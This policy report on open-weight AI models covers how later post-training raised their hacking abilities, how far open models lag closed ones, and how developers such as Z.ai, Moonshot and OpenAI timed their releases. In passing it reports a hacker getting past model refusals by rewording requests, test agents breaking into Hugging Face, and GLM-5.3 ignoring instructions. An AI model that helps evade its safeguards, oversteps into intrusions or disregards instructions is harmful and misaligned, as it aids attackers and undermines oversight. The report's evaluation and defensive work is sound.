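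DeepSeek's gains were even larger than Z.ai's on some tests. DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, gives V4-Pro's score on CyberGym as 52.7% for the preview and 83.3% for the official version. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4-Pro rose from 12.8% to 62.7% and V4-Flash from 7.3% to 54.4%. On Artificial Analysis's index, V4-Flash rose from 40 to 50, passing the preview of V4-Pro, which scored 44 and is roughly six times as large. Three months of further work made more difference than the gap in size, so a regulator that exempted small models from testing would have missed V4-Flash's gain.

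DeepSeek's case is weaker evidence of headroom. The pre-trained weights may have changed while the structure stayed the same, although *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, also from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the improvement largely to a new round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek had also labelled the April versions as previews, so users could expect something better. But anyone could download the previews, and a regulator who tested them in April would have learned very little about what the same design could do by August.

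### Could outsiders have made the same gains?

GLM-5.3 shows that GLM-5.2's base model could be made much more capable, but Z.ai itself made the improvements. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the weights without the company's training data, computing power or experience. They may also have had a slightly different starting point, because Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 from the base model, before any post-training, instead of from the finished GLM-5.2.

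The missing training data is probably a serious obstacle. The software that runs the training is open source, but Z.ai hasn't disclosed the data it added for GLM-5.3. The model learned by attempting tasks in simulated workspaces. In one, it had to find out why a machine learning engineer's training system had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the results were still as good. Z.ai needed more of these workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts, and Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Building the workspaces still took "a meaningful amount of human-in-the-loop work", according to Z.ai's launch post, as quoted by The AI Wire.

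A well-funded outsider can overcome these obstacles. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, built its Composer 2 model from the published weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It first continued the pre-training with an emphasis on code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's results on public programming benchmarks as comparable to those of the best models. Cursor then trained a stronger model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi weights.

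Cursor's training of Composer 2 took far more computation than the low-compute enhancements in Epoch AI's 2023 survey. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, so Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much as Moonshot's. An outsider who does this much training still saves some of the cost of a new model, but the upgrade itself is expensive.

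At the other extreme, Wei and colleagues improved an open model's performance on hacking exercises with about $16 of computing, but those exercises were much easier than ExploitGym's. Nobody has published how much a capable outside team could improve GLM-5.2 for, say, $100,000 or $1 million. An evaluator could find out fairly directly by giving several teams the June weights and different budgets, then comparing their models with GLM-5.3. A regulator could then judge how much of a developer's later gain to count as a risk of the original release.

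The skill required may also be falling. PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent with a single H100 chip can improve small models through post-training. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, so an outsider could hand some of the work to the model they want to improve. The test covers only small models, though, and doesn't show that an agent could run training on the scale of Z.ai's or Cursor's.

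Most outsiders didn't need to reproduce the gain, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights too, after a delay for safety tests that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported as two weeks. Until that release, GLM-5.2's potential for improvement had no practical effect for users who couldn't train models. The decision whether to publish GLM-5.3 therefore still mattered, because withholding it would have denied the new abilities to people who could only download a finished model, though not to companies able to train GLM-5.2 further themselves.

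### Gains from a harness alone

Outsiders can also make a model more capable without training it, by using a better harness. The cleanest evidence of a harness's effect on hacking comes from Lee and Brumley, who ran the same models on the same V8 flaws in different set-ups. In a plain set-up, GPT-5.5 took control of which instructions the program ran next on only one of the 41 flaws. In OpenAI's Codex software, it went one step further on that flaw and ran arbitrary code. No other publicly available model ran arbitrary code on any flaw in any set-up, while Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws in the plain one.

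Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models halfway through a task, which helped some and hurt others. They concluded that such additions can save time and money, but that weaker models fail to build attacks for other reasons. In their tests, the choice of model mattered much more than the software around it. They published the work in May 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out, and mainly compared hosted models, so an open model might respond differently.

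A harness may help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. The security company Semgrep tested systems on a type of mistake in web applications that lets a user open somebody else's records, for example by changing a number in a web address. It measured performance by F1, a score that falls when a system misses real flaws or raises false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two versions of Claude Code at 37% and 28%, but Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline reached 53% to 61%. Another company, Graphistry, found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35.

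eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, which reports both comparisons, cautions that Semgrep's is not a clean contest between models, because the pipeline had a workflow designed for the job. Graphistry changed both the model and the harness. Neither result therefore shows how much a specialised harness would add to GLM-5.2. To find out, someone would have to run that model inside Semgrep's pipeline and again without it.

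A plausible explanation for the difference between the two kinds of task is that a programmer can lay out in advance the steps for finding one known kind of mistake, such as listing every page that displays a record and checking who is allowed to open it. Building an attack on V8 requires a long series of decisions that depend on what the model has just learned, so a programmer can't plan them ahead of time. If this is right, a harness discovered late is most likely to matter for routine searches over large amounts of code.

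### Which gains need a new base model

*Prescriptive Scaling* is the broadest evidence on how far post-training can take models with a given amount of pre-training. It uses scores from about 5,000 existing versions of models and more than 2,000 newly tested ones, from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, using the curve

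$$q(C) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log_{10} C)}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in pre-training. The curve starts at $y_0$, rises as $C$ grows, and flattens out at $y_0 + L$. The other two numbers, $a$ and $b$, set where it rises and how steeply. If post-training techniques kept getting better at using the same amount of pre-training, the whole curve would move up over time.

The curve barely changed on four of the six tests, which cover science, general knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers fitted it to one period and checked it against the next, the share of models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimated top score on hard competition problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro,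 a test that depends more on knowledge.

These figures don't directly measure how much old weights can still be improved. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2026 may have had much more pre-training than one from 2022, and the researchers' curve for a fixed amount of computation also mixes improved versions of old base models with new ones. On mathematics, that curve rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training. This suggests the newest techniques work best on strong base models, so a technique invented next year may do little for the small open models of a few years ago.

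None of the six tests covers hacking or long tasks on a computer, where GLM-5.3 improved most. Those tasks probably resemble mathematics more than general knowledge. A program can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check a mathematical answer, so a developer can reward a model for success millions of times without asking a person. If that is why mathematics scores kept rising, post-training should still be able to improve hacking ability a lot, even in base models that people have already downloaded.

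Knowledge improved much less in the recent models. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GLM-5.3 scored 91.7%. That test left little room for improvement. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, leaves much more, and without tools GLM-5.2 scored 40.5% on it in DeepSeek's comparison, while GLM-5.3 scored 42.3% in a separate test. To add facts that a model never learned, developers may need a new or extended pre-training run. Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 more pre-training on code before starting reinforcement learning, and Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better knowledge in the base model led to better results afterwards. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the company is training its next model, a much larger one, from scratch with ten times as much total computation.

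It is risky to assume that an old model is safe in areas where the danger depends on knowledge. GLM-5.3 scored 62.5% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools such as web search, compared with 54.7% for GLM-5.2. The gain without tools was much smaller. The official version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro beat its preview by 5 points when neither used tools and by nearly 12 when both did. Post-training had made both models better at finding and using information that their weights didn't contain. A developer that removes dangerous biology from the pre-training data therefore also has to consider what a better-trained version of the model could look up.

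## How much warning closed models give before open ones catch up

GLM-5.3's hacking ability surprised Z.ai in the summer of 2026, but a closed model had already reached that level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic kept its training method private but published the model's results. Such results are a form of early disclosure, often available months before anyone gets the same capability from open weights. They give a vague warning, because a closed model's score doesn't show whether a particular open base model could match it.

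### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and users saw only summaries of the model's reasoning.

DeepSeek published R1's weights on January 20, 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. The company had used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers it could check automatically. It also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs, but not the training data or code.

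The effect was therefore public for 130 days before the method was. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the same lag by looking for the first closed model that had matched R1's score on a general index. The lag would be longer for the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. On Epoch AI's capability index, o1-preview scores 134.6 and the full o1 scores 140.6. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, released more than five months after the full o1, scores 139.6.

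DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and built R1 on the same base. V3 was 9.8 months behind the best closed models, the widest gap in the data from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*. R1, released less than four weeks later, was only about four months behind on a related index. V3's score had greatly understated what its base model could do. But o1-preview had been out for over three months when DeepSeek published V3, so observers had good reason to suspect that reinforcement learning could add a lot. Few people outside DeepSeek could have tested this, because they didn't have the training recipe.

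### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, UK AISI gave its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and the April preview of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or breaking into a website. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 typically require more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

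The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The main example was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. The study's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on this network.

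UK AISI gives these simulated attacks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. A model might also stall because it can't plan a long operation, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The networks had no active defenders, so the results overstate what either kind of model could do against a well-protected company.

The lag had been six to ten months in UK AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. In the new study, UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. That slight underestimate does not include gains from further training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3 a month later.

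Open models' lower prices also narrow the gap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past a difficult step by luck.

The July study warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that they did. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. The institute concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

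### Why other estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate for hacking is similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Estimates for general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer one for the period since January 2026. The longest estimates come from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests by the team behind WeirdML, a machine learning test that is one of the 17.

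| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
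| *How far behind are open models* | Various, public tests | First to reach each score | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, private tests | First to reach each score | 8 to 10 months |

The lag varies partly because the tests measure different abilities. When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's general index but about five months behind at hacking AISI's simulated networks. But GLM-5.2 was about two months further behind in overall ability than in hacking, according to CAISI's comparisons.

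The choice of tests matters as much. *How far behind are open models* measures the lag from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open model does. The lag is nearly twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily see, as on public ones. This is probably because developers of open models train for the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. The private tests may also be unfair to open models, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

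A test that is too easy hides the lag. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, so those tests missed a large difference in the ability to build attacks. Limits on computation can also distort a comparison. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, put the lag in hacking at about 5.7 months. Raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens let GPT-5.3-Codex handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours.

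Finally, the lag depends on the measurement date, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed.

Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up. yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two releases were only weeks apart, so whether the gap seems to be closing depends largely on which one the comparison starts from.

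All these methods measure past leads, but a defender wants to know when open models will match today's closed models. The estimates also leave out any lead that hasn't ended yet, however long it has lasted. Four months is a reasonable planning assumption for hacking, but the next lead could easily be two months or ten.

### What shortens the lead or hides it

A closed model's developer decides when the public learns about a new capability. Suppose a company has the capability in month 0 and keeps quiet for $h$ months. Once it publishes results, others need $a$ months to get the same capability into an open model. Without any announcement, they would get there in month $b$ by themselves. If $b$ is at least as large as $a$, the public's warning is

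$$\min(a,\; b-h)$$

or nothing if $h$ is larger than $b$. With the invented values $a = 4$ and $b = 8$, an immediate announcement gives four months' warning and the open model arrives in month 4. If the company waits four months, the warning is still four months, but the open model arrives in month 8. After that, each further month of secrecy removes a month of warning. If the company tells selected defenders in month 0 and nobody leaks it, they could have the full eight months.

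Independent rediscovery can shorten either interval. DeepSeek's R1 seems to have been mostly a rediscovery prompted by an announcement. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says DeepSeek turned to reasoning models extremely quickly, ahead of many American companies. Later replications suggested that R1's recipe didn't need OpenAI's outputs.

Distillation mainly shortens $a$, since a rival can start collecting a hosted model's answers as soon as the model launches. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies have both commercial and security reasons to object to distillation.

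It is unclear how many months distillation saves. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's comparatively weak hacking results as support for the accusation. Those results are weak evidence. A student model might well learn little about hacking from a teacher that refuses to help with it, but a company that had done less training on hacking would get the same results. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which should have made it hard to distil, but GLM-5.3 still came close to its ExploitBench score within about four months.

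If companies publish less about how they train models, followers may need longer to catch up, which lengthens the warning. But if companies keep their strongest models internal and say nothing about them, the public may learn of a capability only when an open model has it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in the index earlier with private models. If so, open models are further behind than the published lags suggest, but defenders outside the companies get no extra warning. Outsiders can't calculate the extra lag, because companies rarely reveal when an unreleased model first reached a given level.

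Forecasts can sometimes give a longer warning. Meserole argues that Mythos-level hacking should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview reached 93%. But forecasters need a trend to extend. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long hacking operations on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Scores on that test gave no warning until closed models began solving tasks a few months later. Kimi K3 has since solved some too.

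### What people can do in four months

Some commentators think a lead this short makes it pointless to restrict closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems, since everyone will eventually be able to run a model like Mythos 5 at home. Uren gives the example of a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten policy violations, and the hacker got past these by rewording the requests. Uren thinks an open model could now do the same job.

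UK AISI draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. It describes the lead as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities are available without safeguards. It also wants organisations to improve their basic security, so the disagreement is about whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile. Uren's hacker is not strong evidence against such a delay, because the case involved routine attacks with models already on general sale, whereas the restrictions on Mythos Preview were meant to delay much more advanced attacks.

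Defenders used the delay to look for flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the head start. That count doesn't show how many fixes reached users. If fixes took 63 days on average, the software-sector figure that Landolt and colleagues used, and each flaw had a constant daily chance of being fixed, about 14% of the flaws known on the first day would still be open after four months. Flaws found later would have had less time to be fixed.

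Fixing flaws before open models catch up is also safer than fixing them afterwards. Programmers often publish a correction in a project's public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim.

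It is hard to tell how much harm the head start prevented. In early autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been openly released in April. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, with little evidence of new harm. Then came a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may undersell the turbulence. The wave is ambiguous evidence of harm, since defenders now know about every disclosed flaw. The lack of evident harm after GLM-5.3's release is ambiguous too, because it followed more than four months of defensive work that could not have come first if Mythos had been openly released in April.

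Some defenders can do more with a few months' warning than others. A browser maker can ship an update quickly, but a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. For a hospital with old equipment and few security staff, four months may be enough to disconnect the most exposed machines and check its backups, but probably not to replace its systems.

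A regulator could use the four months to test the leading open models and ask their developers about the next release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after release, so several rounds of testing would fit in that time, though new legislation usually wouldn't. Before publishing a model's weights, an open developer can use a closed model's results as a target and see how close its own model gets with more training. If that took about a month, as Z.ai's extra training did, a developer that started when the closed model came out would have time to spare.

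All of this evidence is about hacking or general ability, and UK AISI cautions against applying its estimate to anything else. The closest comparison for biology is OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3, which did about equally well on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI released o3 less than four months before gpt-oss, but it made both models, so the gap is weak evidence of how quickly another developer would catch up.

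## What developers did with what they knew: four open releases

A developer can learn about a model's dangers from its own tests, from outside evaluators or from what closed models can already do, but it still has to decide whether to act on that knowledge. OpenAI faced this decision with GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025, as did Moonshot AI with Kimi K3 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. The developers published the weights in all four cases, though what they knew beforehand may have changed the dates or conditions of release.

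To judge whether this knowledge changed what a developer did, one has to estimate what the developer would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best evidence is the release dates that developers announced before test results came in and their usual practice with similar models.

### GPT-2: nine months in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version because it worried that people would use the largest one to produce misleading text in bulk. It then released bigger versions in stages. Commey counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest version's weights.

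OpenAI knew how fluent the model was, but had little evidence of how much harm people would do with it. Everyone else could study the smaller versions and guess what the largest would be like. OpenAI's concern about harm almost certainly affected when and how it released the model, since AI researchers at the time often published a model together with its paper.

The delay had less effect on who could get the capability. Two students replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the largest version, so people with enough skill and computing power could build a substitute within months. Only people who needed a finished model had to wait for somebody to publish one.

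OpenAI was worried about GPT-2 as it stood, rather than about what later techniques might add to it. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will delay a release over a suspected danger, but it reveals little about how developers respond when they expect later techniques to enhance a model.

### gpt-oss: a delay to find out more

Six years later, in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss, planned for the following week, so that the company could run more safety tests. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. To measure the danger, the company tested versions of the model that it had deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. It published gpt-oss on August 5, after those versions had mostly scored below o3.

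OpenAI had particular reason to worry about biology because it had recently begun treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in that field, and a new model could realistically reach the same level. Wallace and colleagues also explain that they gave more weight to what gpt-oss would add to existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the model. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an adversary could already get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

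Before the release, only OpenAI and a few outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, knew about these tests in any detail. OpenAI then published the results but kept the fine-tuned weights private and gave only an outline of the training, to avoid giving adversaries a recipe.

OpenAI delayed the release before it had the final results, so it did so because it wanted to know more. The results then supported the original plan. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but that the study was not a final judgement of the risk, which would also have to consider safeguards, likely attackers and other evidence.

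It's hard to tell how much the results influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI may have been ready to cancel the release if a fine-tuned version had reached the "High" level, or it may have been determined to publish and used the tests as a justification. The company delayed the release by weeks and used a lot of computing for the tests, which is some evidence that the answer mattered to it, although a thorough test is also good publicity. The thresholds it set in advance would be better evidence, but they remain private.

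A test can be useful even when it does not change the decision to release a model. A company that would cancel a release after a bad result will still go ahead after a good one, and most results may be good. In the earlier invented example, the test raised an alarm 14% of the time, so a developer that acted on every alarm would still publish 86% of its models on schedule. If a test finds that a model adds little to what people can already get, publishing it can be the right response.

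The open models available for comparison also changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio's analysis did not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after it was finished. Each strong open rival reduced the risk that gpt-oss would add. A developer can therefore lower its model's marginal risk by waiting for others to release theirs, without making its own model any safer.

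By the summer of 2026, much stronger open models were available, so attackers had little reason to spend money improving gpt-oss. Any room for improvement that OpenAI missed now matters less in practice, but the arrival of better models doesn't confirm that OpenAI's estimate of the worst case was right.

### Kimi K3: a public assessment four days before release

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, offering hosted access immediately and promising the weights by July 27. Outsiders could therefore use the model for eleven days before they could download it. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026), UK AISI planned to test the model. It did so with its American counterpart, CAISI.

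UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, rates the model well below the best closed models at hacking but above GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code using any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest closed models did so with an average of 20.

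The institutes also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once, whereas the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

The institutes could easily have missed Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, they had a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of seeing no complete attack. An attacker who can keep trying would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two for a model that succeeds 70% of the time. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A real attack would usually be harder, partly because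 the simulated network did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had to switch off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. The gap between what an ordinary user could get from Kimi K3 and from a closed model was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

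Comparing Kimi K3 with closed models also doesn't show its marginal risk, because someone who wants to download a model and remove its safeguards can't do that with a closed one. For that person, the relevant substitute was GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was clearly better, so the fact that it was below the frontier is less reassuring than it sounds. The increase was modest, and releasing the model may well have been reasonable.

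Moonshot published the weights on July 27, "as promised earlier this month" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The assessment had no visible effect on whether or when the company released the model. The licence is stricter than Kimi K2's, but for commercial reasons. A business that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months.

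The outcome doesn't show whether Moonshot considered the assessment or ignored it. Even a cautious company might have read it, decided that the added risk was small, and kept to its schedule, as a company that ignored it would have done. Only a much worse assessment result could have shown the difference. Four days was also very little time to rebuild the model's safeguards, though Moonshot could have postponed the release.

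The institutes' early report on Kimi K3 was still an improvement on CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which came only after the model's weights were public. The report gave security teams at least a few days' notice that a more capable open model was coming and that its safeguards would not stop offensive work.

But the notice covered the model only in its existing form. The institutes could run only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They reported no attempt to fine-tune it. Ranking a model against its current competitors can't rule out a jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced a few weeks later.

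Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, far more than a small company or a lone hacker usually has. However, Willison reports that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hosted models. By publishing the weights, Moonshot had given up control over access even for people who would never download them.

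### GLM-5.3: two extra weeks

Z.ai had the most direct warning of the three developers, because it had seen GLM-5.3's hacking ability grow faster than expected during post-training. It announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, published the model's hacking scores, and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks.

Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, while Z.ai tested it further and strengthened its safeguards. In a statement quoted by the website traeai, Z.ai wrote that such capabilities "create clear dual-use risks" and that it was "therefore taking a staged approach". Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

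Z.ai did not treat the danger as a reason to keep the weights private. It argued on X that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, according to Axios. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source software for its maintainers. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Restricting certain functions to verified users works only on Z.ai's own servers, so anyone able to run the published weights could avoid the restriction.

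The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted on June 14 that Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, was already available to paying subscribers. Its weights came out two days later. A short hosted stage was therefore not unusual for the company, and its concern about hacking probably accounts for no more than about 12 days of the delay.

GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller model, with 320 billion weights to GLM-5.3's 753 billion. It had been popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, though no one outside Z.ai knew for certain what it was. Z.ai confirmed its identity in August and published its weights the same day, apparently while still holding back those of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

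In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that this release was dangerous in itself, because anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, and it needs so little supervision that attackers could repeat attacks automatically. This is one developer's judgement rather than a measurement, and Z.ai may have had good reason to consider the smaller model less dangerous. But DeepSeek's V4-Flash had just shown how much a small model can gain from retraining, so size alone would have been a poor reason to skip the delay.

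Of the four cases, GLM-5.3 provides the best evidence that specific knowledge about a model's capability changed its release. Z.ai gave hacking as its reason for delaying the release, the delay was longer than with GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3-Flash was not delayed. The company may also have had other motives. A warning that a model is too dangerous to publish immediately is good advertising, and the US government appeared to be considering rules for open models at the time. Even so, it's hard to explain the delay without the test results.

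### OpenAI's objection

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, criticised the coming release in *The Defender's Window* within days of the announcement. He wrote that OpenAI had been giving its strongest hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, while other companies had published open models just a few months behind. To him, the next one, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post links to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out.

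Brockman told companies to start using AI immediately to find and fix their own flaws, and recommended OpenAI's products for the job. He did not ask Z.ai to cancel the release. OpenAI also competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers see open models as dangerous. His prediction could still be right, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

Brockman also admitted in his post that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking ability, as shown in July when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. Commey adds that OpenAI's investigation found the main cause was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI could act on its mistake because it still controlled that model.

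*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat justifies, citing the joint assessment in which Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same test, so Kimi K3's failures were weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do.

### What testers learned after GLM-5.3's release

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and CAISI's assessment came out on September 17. A government assessment of Kimi K3, the weaker of the two models at hacking, came out before that model's weights.

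Outside tests mostly confirmed Z.ai's warning. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Irregular, an AI security company, reported in October that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

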